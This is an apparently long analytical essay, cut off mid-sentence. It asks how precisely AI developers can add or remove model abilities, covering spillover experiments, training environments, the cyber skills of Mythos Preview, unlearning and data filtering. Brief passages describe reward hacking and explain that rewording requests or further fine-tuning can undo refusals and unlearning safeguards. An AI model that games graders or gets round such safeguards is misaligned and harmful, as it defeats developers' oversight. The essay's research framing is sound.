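Epoch AI found a lower median correlation, 0.73, between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small drop may reflect a common ability, but differences in release date would also produce it. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, and some of its tests cover models from 2019 to 2025.

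Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for the same known benchmarks. Larger training budgets are another shared cause, and Kearns (2026) tested part of their effect in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average correlation between scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted. Most of the correlation therefore remains, and it could come from a shared ability or from something else that good models have in common, such as better data.

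How much the first factor dominates also depends on the statistical method. In the raw scores, Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. After a transformation that allowed for scores flattening out near the bottom and top of a test, there were two large factors instead, of about 41% and 37%.

Comparing only models from the same period reduces the effect of time. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 on, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. The drop could reflect growing specialisation, but four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges.

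The cause of the correlation matters more to the steering argument than its size. If the correlation is contingent, abilities do rise together, as Clark describes, but they do so because companies pay for each one, and a company could decide to pay for fewer.

### Training on one thing and measuring another

Only an experiment can show whether improving one ability also improves another. It would measure spillover, the gain in one ability caused by training aimed at another.

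Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base is an Alibaba model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy, rewarding correct final answers, and trained two others to imitate solutions written by a larger model.

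Reinforcement raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8. Scores also rose in programming (29.7 to 40.6), graduate-level science (42.6 to 57.7), and medical questions (37.6 to 40.2). Even on tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in conversation, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2. The imitating copies also got better at mathematics, but their averages on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 21.1 and 29.0. Whether training on mathematics helped or harmed other abilities therefore depended on the training method. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's internal representations and word probabilities much less than imitation did.

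They summarise spillover with an index:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Most of the reinforced copy's 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning comes from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A figure of 79.6 would mean that about four-fifths of the improvement carried over, but without that test the same formula gives about 15. Imitation raised the planning score even further, so the original model's low score may have been due more to not answering in the expected form than to poor planning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a clearer case. Its starting model got only 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it did not follow the template for answers. Imitation training on a different kind of mathematical task brought the score to 55%, and reinforcement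 brought it to 65%.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less spillover. They compared 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from. On average, scores rose 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task covered in training and fell 3.19 points on other kinds, although individual models' changes on those other kinds ranged from a 28-point loss to a 24-point gain.

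Published models differ in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems. The first copy trained on mathematics, the second on code, and the third on questions that require specialist knowledge. None improved significantly on the other two areas combined. Training on mathematics improved code scores, but training on either mathematics or code lowered scores on the knowledge tests, which covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Oddly, training on the knowledge questions improved mathematics scores but not scores on the knowledge tests. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

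*Breaking Barriers* probably disagrees with Huan and colleagues partly because it started with different models. Its models could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from simply learning how to answer a question.

Results vary even between mathematics and code. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models that practiced picking the best of several candidate answers in mathematics also chose better in code, but practice on code did little for mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely helped with code or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

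Some of the apparent spillover from training on mathematics may have little to do with mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, where a second model trained on human preferences scored the answers. The chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as the mathematics training did. Perhaps both kinds of training mostly draw out abilities that the model already had from pretraining. But answers to open-ended requests improved substantially only when the preference model supplied the reward, and levelled off when an automatic check did. This limits how much training on checkable problems can be expected to improve work that has no answer key.

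### Working habits

Spillover from one occupation to another would matter most for the labour market. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data and so has an interest in the result. They trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, none of them software engineering, that involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers. The model first imitated successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised through reinforcement learning.

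On 40 office tasks held back for testing, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix problems in real software projects, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and on a set of command-line tasks it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. These figures come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals, and the last gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

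The way the model worked also changed. On the software tasks, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, a companion paper on the same run, that the model had become better at setting goals, keeping track of its situation and verifying results, which both office work and programming require. They call the link to the structure of the training tasks a hypothesis. The model may also have picked up habits from Kimi K2.6. Either way, part of this spillover looks like a change in propensity, because the original model could already run tests but often didn't.

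Habits learned on some tasks seem to transfer well to others in the same field. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised the scores of Kimi K2.7 Code on all six coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. One benchmark involves building complete systems, which takes hours, far longer than any of the training tasks. On that benchmark, the model went from completing one task in 20 to five in 20. The researchers think the model mainly learned to finish its work. Before this training, its typical failed attempt on one of the benchmarks already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

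### Uneven models

A model's overall score does not always predict how well it does on a single test, so a general factor can't fully explain performance. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a classic test of abstract reasoning that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with the average of standard benchmarks (0.09), though the comparison covered at most ten models, from 2025 and earlier. In another test, models searched a grid of boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. People did about equally well with text and images.

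Abilities can also rise unevenly within one profession. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws, but they had also greatly increased their spending on looking for them.

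### The size of the spillover

The table sets the direct gain beside the gain elsewhere for three of the experiments, in percentage points.

| Training | Gain in the trained area | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on mathematics, 14 billion parameters (Huan and colleagues) | +26.1 | science +15.1, programming +10.9, medical questions +2.6 |
| Reinforcement on mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | +3.1 | code and knowledge tests together −1.8 |
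| Imitation, then reinforcement, on office tasks, 122 billion parameters (Mehta and colleagues) | +17.5 | software projects +5.8, command-line tasks +2.8 |

Where spillover was positive, it ranged from a tenth of the direct gain to nearly three-fifths. These ratios are only a rough guide, because points on different tests aren't equivalent and the largest ratios come from a model that was also learning to answer questions at all. Spillover seems strongest among mathematics, science and programming, and between long tasks that call for the same working habits. It is weak, and sometimes negative, from mathematics or code to fields such as law and medicine, which require a lot of subject knowledge.

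All these experiments add a modest amount of post-training to a finished model. A new generation of models usually also gets better pretraining, which probably improves far more abilities at once. It is debatable whether this counts as spillover. Web text includes court judgments and medical textbooks, so a model that learns to predict it is also training on law and medicine.

Abilities have therefore risen together in recent models, but this only weakly limits developers' choice of which abilities to improve. A company that trains its model intensively on programming can expect some improvement in mathematics and perhaps in long office tasks, but not much in law or medicine unless it trains for those too.

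## How precisely can developers raise an ability they choose?

A company that wants its model to be better at law or bookkeeping usually has to train it for that work, and the leading companies now do this for a long list of occupations. The third premise of the steering argument is that developers cannot cleanly add or remove a single ability. Developers have far more practice at adding abilities than removing them, and their success depends heavily on whether a computer can check the work.

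### Training for a chosen skill

Suppose a developer wants its model to analyse sales figures in a spreadsheet. The developer first turns the skill into tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw records. Experts write many such tasks and solve some of them, and the model learns to imitate their solutions. Engineers then build a training environment, such as a working copy of Excel with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference answer. The model practises there through reinforcement learning, and the developer measures its progress on tasks kept out of training.

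Barber and Denain describe such environments in an article for Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it has to work out growth rates for a list of companies.

Reinforcement only works on tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

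signal = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

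Reinforcement alone therefore cannot teach a skill the model completely lacks. Training the model to imitate expert solutions helps because it can raise the success rate above zero. A developer can also mix easy and hard tasks, since practice on the easy ones may enable the model to solve the hard ones.

### Work that a computer can check

Programming suits this method because software can test the model's code at little cost. However, several solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others. Office tasks with a definite result also suit it, because a grader can check whether the right expense report is in the system or whether a customer's record has the new address. Barber and Denain found that demand for such tasks was growing quickly, and one founder said that AI companies look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

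The check must also be hard to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug in a software project might find a later version and copy the fix. The grader would then reward it for looking up the answer. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently treated resistance to it as a top priority. One founder said making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

Most professional work has no answer key, so AI companies pay experts to write one. In the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace themselves", 凤凰网, 2026), a former marketing writer called Katya describes a project for Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal, which took hours. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training,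 and the project stopped two days after she started.

Such a list is called a rubric. A second model can score new answers against it, and those scores can serve as rewards. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) proposes also using the separate criteria to work out which skills a model lacks. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks like financial analysis and advertising copy, but the model learns to satisfy the written criteria, which may leave out things a good analyst cares about. Rubrics are less useful when the result takes months to appear, as in teaching a class or managing a team.

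Tests cover occupations just as unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public benchmarks to the 923 occupations in an official American classification. Only 208 occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor sells tests, which gives it a reason to stress the gaps, and AI companies have private tests that the map leaves out. Still, a developer that cannot measure a skill will find it hard to train for it deliberately.

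### What companies pay for

According to Barber and Denain, a September 2025 news report said that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Their interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack might cost $300,000. At those prices, a faithful copy with 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $800,000. Training on those tasks would add about $1.2 million in computing costs, if one supplier's estimate of $2,400 per task is right.

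Some of this money goes into particular occupations. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes a secret OpenAI project called Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers earned $150 an hour building financial models of transactions such as restructurings and stock-market flotations. Each was expected to deliver one Excel model a week, following instructions that specified details such as margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI confirmed only that it uses experts in different fields, hired through outside suppliers, to improve and evaluate its AI models.

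Mercor supplies many of these experts. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists doctors, lawyers and social workers among its recruits. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make large AI models. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announced another $750 million of investment at a valuation of $20 billion. Earlier in the year, Mercor had acquired Deeptune, whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications for AI agents to practise in. Foody counts more than five million experts in the company's network, but the Chinese feature cites Mercor's figure of about 30,000 working in a typical week.

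This spending is the strongest evidence that developers partly choose their models' abilities. If general training reliably taught a model to lay out a merger analysis the way a bank expects, OpenAI would have little reason to pay bankers to demonstrate it. The spending also shows which occupations the companies have in mind, so they cannot claim to be surprised by every effect on those occupations.

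Spending on a skill does not guarantee that the model learns it, however. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people have built buggy copies of websites, and several interviewees found quality control harder than finding experts. The budgets are also small compared with spending on computing, which is projected to reach around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026. But some of that computing is used to train models in these same environments, so the comparison understates how much of the effort is aimed at chosen skills. The office-task experiment by Mehta and colleagues shows that such training can work, although their model still failed most of the new tasks.

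### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If reinforcement learning only brought out abilities that pretraining had already left in a model, developers would have less choice than their spending suggests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

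pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages at most 50% because it never solves the second problem.

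Across the model families and benchmarks they tested, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more reliably without teaching it new ways of reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

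One weakness of pass@k is that a model making hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) examined 239 solutions with correct final answers and found that 96.7% used faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions from their own study by hand. The original model had rarely solved 25 of the problems in a set of school-level questions, but it had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found the pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so guessing probably does not explain the whole result.

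Researchers on the other side use tasks where they control what the model knows beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two functions, f and g, separately and kept the combination f(g(x)) out of the training data. The models then learned to combine them through reinforcement, and the skill carried over to new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement builds new composite skills out of simpler ones. On this view, an ability can be new even if the model already had all its parts.

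The original measure may also miss what happens when a model uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding the name of a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, on the same 200 questions. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the original model solved 77 of 100 sequential questions, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the copy trained by imitation solved 73. On mathematics without tools, the original model and the reinforcement learning copy both solved 84.

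The gain over the original is small. The reinforced copy solved five questions that the original could not and failed one that the original solved. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The evidence that it beats the imitating copy is stronger, with nine questions that only the reinforced copy solved and one that only the imitating copy solved. Imitation had helped in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where the examples came from a stronger model's reasoning. Zhai and colleagues built their examples from the passages that supported each answer, so the quality of the examples may explain why the results differ.

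Qu argues that the result depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement makes it succeed more often. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, it may learn to do so if it succeeds often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks some of the component skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, models that performed every component reliably did not improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement brought large gains.

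Other recent work points to the same obstacle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems just beyond its reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement can help create an ability, but only when combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), called the debate unresolved.

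For steering, whether a skill was already latent matters less than whether training can make it reliable. A model that prepares a company's accounts correctly once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless somebody can easily pick out the correct version. Raising its success rate to 90% would change accountants' work. Whether the skill was latent does affect the cost of training, however. If a model never succeeds at a task, a developer has to supply expert examples, easier tasks or more pretraining before reinforcement can help. This may be why the companies buy so many demonstrations along with their environments.

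### Where Mythos Preview's security skills came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They credited general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said had also made the model better at repairing software.

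Their best-known evidence comes from the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox that Mozilla later fixed. When they asked it to turn those flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

A jump of this size does not require special training. An attack, like other long tasks, succeeds only if every part of it does, so a moderate gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of successes. The difference is smaller when partial progress is counted. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Only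 Mythos Preview ever finished the attack, in three of ten attempts.

A researcher with no inside information suspected that Anthropic had in fact used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, because the gains were very large in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. More pretraining tends to improve many abilities modestly, whereas a spike in one ability usually comes from training aimed at it. Security would also be an almost ideal subject for such training, because confirming that an attack worked is much easier than devising one.

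Carlini and colleagues' account supports the point about checking. They concentrated on memory errors partly because automatic tools can tell real ones from false alarms, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox flaws they found with Opus 4.6 and reported. But this shows only that Anthropic could have trained the model on attacks. The uneven profile is also ambiguous, because security draws on programming more than most subjects do, and programming had improved too.

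Epoch AI's review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Of the two versions tested, an early internal one was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come late in development, which is consistent with either reinforcement learning on attacks or more practice at ordinary programming.

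Gains within security were also uneven. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, learned of just one minor flaw from Mythos Preview, along with four false alarms. There may have been few flaws left to find, since earlier models were already good at finding them and other AI tools had reportedly searched curl before. That could explain why the model found so little, even though better general reasoning might be expected to help it find flaws as well as exploit them.

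Both explanations could be partly true, because "explicitly" is a loose term. For example, a training task that rewards a model for reproducing a reported crash counts as programming but trains many of the skills an attacker needs. It would help to have a list of Mythos Preview's training environments, especially one that showed which of them rewarded a working attack, and security scores from versions saved before and after each stage of training. The most decisive test would be to train the same pretrained model again without any security tasks and repeat the Firefox experiment. Anthropic's explanation would be right if the new version still produced well over a hundred working attacks, whereas only a handful would mean that the skill had come mainly from targeted training.

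What the case means for steering depends on which account is right. If Anthropic's is, a company that set out to improve programming also got a powerful ability in security, another well-paid occupation. If the rival account is right, security is an example of how quickly a developer can raise an ability once it decides to.

### Specialised and general systems

A developer can also build a separate system for a single skill. OpenAI tried this in competitive programming, as described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company gave o1, a general model trained to reason at length, further reinforcement learning on programming and called the result o1-ioi. Engineers also designed a procedure for the contest. The system generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped and tested them, and submitted up to 50 per problem.

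At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it near the middle of the field. OpenAI later tested o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions but without the hand-designed procedure. It scored about 396 points, enough for a gold medal. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, the extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the hand-designed procedure raised it further to 2214, but o3 reached 2724.

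The comparison shows that a newer general model can overtake a specialist and make the specialist's hand-built methods unnecessary. It does not show that o3 acquired its programming ability without anyone intending it. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, and programming problems with automatic tests are among the best material for that training. Besides being more general, o3 came from a newer generation and so started from a stronger model than the specialist did.

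There is still a commercial case for specialised models in 2026. Foody argues that a company can start from a capable open-weight model and train it for its own work with a fraction of the resources that a leading developer needs. He says an agent has to know both how people do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A general model might learn the first from public text or hired experts, but the second is often private. Mercor sells the data and tests for such training, and Foody's announcement doesn't compare a specialised model with the best general one.

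In security, the strongest models in Epoch AI's 2026 review were again general-purpose ones, from the Mythos family. A specialized model's lead may therefore not last long unless its developer keeps training newer versions. But the tasks and graders built for it remain useful after a general model overtakes it, because the developer can use them to train its next general model. A company can keep choosing which occupations to train for even if it sells only one model.

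## How far can developers remove an ability they do not want?

The third premise of the steering argument covers removing abilities as well as adding them. To remove an ability, a developer has to leave the model unable to do something even when a skilled person prompts it and gives it tools. Getting the model to refuse is much easier. Most research on removal concerns dangerous knowledge in biology or computer security, since few companies want to remove ordinary work skills such as bookkeeping. But one of the most detailed experiments removed medical knowledge, which gives some idea of what removing a whole occupation's knowledge would involve.

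### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of unwelcome requests followed by refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing during reinforcement learning. The model becomes less likely to help with such requests but keeps the ability to do so, because what it learned about poisons or malware in pretraining stays in its weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier description of such changes as a "wrapper" that a model learns on top of abilities it keeps. Rewording a request sometimes gets past a refusal, and further training can undo refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has produced it.

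Refusal training does little damage to related skills because the model keeps the underlying knowledge, although it may start refusing harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. Refusal may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers and can monitor how people use it. It offers much less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can train the model further.

### Unlearning after training

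Unlearning methods act on the knowledge more directly. They retrain a finished model so that its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, become useless on one subject and stay the same on others. A leading method called RMU minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = (distance from a random vector, on text to forget) + weight × (distance from the original activations, on text to keep)

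One method has two parts. The first pushes the model towards noise whenever it reads about the unwanted subject, and the second penalises changes to the model when it reads about anything else. A related method, circuit breaking, shifts the model's activations on unwanted text to a direction unrelated to their original one.

These methods can greatly lower a model's test scores on an unwanted ability, but further training can undo the effect. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which greatly reduced its scores on hazardous biology with only minor effects on general ability. When they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology, the protection quickly disappeared. A business that adapted such a model to answer customers' emails might therefore restore the ability without knowing it.

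Rathi and Radford saw something similar when they used RMU, an unlearning method, to make models forget medicine. At first these models predicted medical text much worse than models whose training data had contained almost none. But when both were trained on medical papers, the unlearned models' loss immediately fell steeply, while the other models improved gradually. This is probably because unlearning mostly disrupts access to the knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge itself in place.

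### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the unwanted text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without a filter. They used another model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. If a training document contained at least two of those terms, they used a small classifier to decide whether to discard it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

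O'Brien and colleagues measured the result on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model judged the probability of each answer separately, without seeing the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the models with circuit breaking. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall.

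Filtering also held up much better under further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored none of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and it is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good material, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

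O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping that the models would learn wrong answers in place of right ones, but this often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

#### Removing words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text and can still miss some of the text that teaches the unwanted ability. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

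The researchers labeled tokens as medical using about 600 internal features of a Google model that respond to medical content, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier reads the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers then tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model being trained reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In token removal, a blank marker replaces the medical tokens, so the model never reads them.

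The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used less than 7,000 times the computing power of the smallest, but the gap between the two methods is very wide. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

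On two medical examinations, MedMCQA and MedQA, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Some of their free-text answers to ordinary health questions were fluent but false, and others made no sense. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. For the same loss of medical ability, it lowered biology scores less than document filtering did.

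Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical text needed to recover, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, token removal | 13 |

Document filtering has a much smaller advantage here than in the biology experiment. The two experiments used different models, unlearning methods and measures, so their results may not conflict. Medicine is also a far broader subject than weapons-related biology, and a document filter keeps documents about other subjects that mention it in passing. Legal and accounting knowledge is just as widely scattered, so attempts to remove an occupation's knowledge could face the same problem. The largest models also needed less text to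 recover the ability, as a share of their original training, than smaller ones did. A frontier model may therefore need relatively little training to relearn what was removed, even after careful filtering.

Token removal did not make the models harder to control. Rathi and Radford later trained them to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Models with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make such a model refuse questions about only one speciality.

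### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering requires a developer to decide before pretraining what the model should never learn. A newer approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject but tries to store it where the developer can delete it later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this during pretraining, in which the developer reserves some parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, only the reserved parameters may change. When it trains on other text, the program sets those parameters to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After pretraining, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

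In principle, this method could handle labelling mistakes better than a filter. Rathi and Radford explain that a model may learn from the labelled examples where to store a subject, and then store unlabelled text on that subject in the same place. The method could also save money, because a developer would need only one training run to produce versions with and without the knowledge.

Confining an ability to one part of a model is harder once pretraining is finished. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The method adds new experts, trains the model to move hazardous biology knowledge into them, and then deletes them. When the only step taken to confine the knowledge was restricting which parameters could change, the model still scored 68.4%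 on WMDP-Bio after the deletion, because the original experts already held much of the knowledge. Further steps moved more of it into the new experts, but the rest of the model still accounted for between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the score until a final cleanup stage removed them.

### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments on biology and medicine concerned knowledge in small models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce a practical skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. According to the company's Kimi blog, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

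During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared this version with one trained with both left in, using an in-house test in which the model had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the results for K3 and for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

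| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The share of the improvement over K3 that survived is

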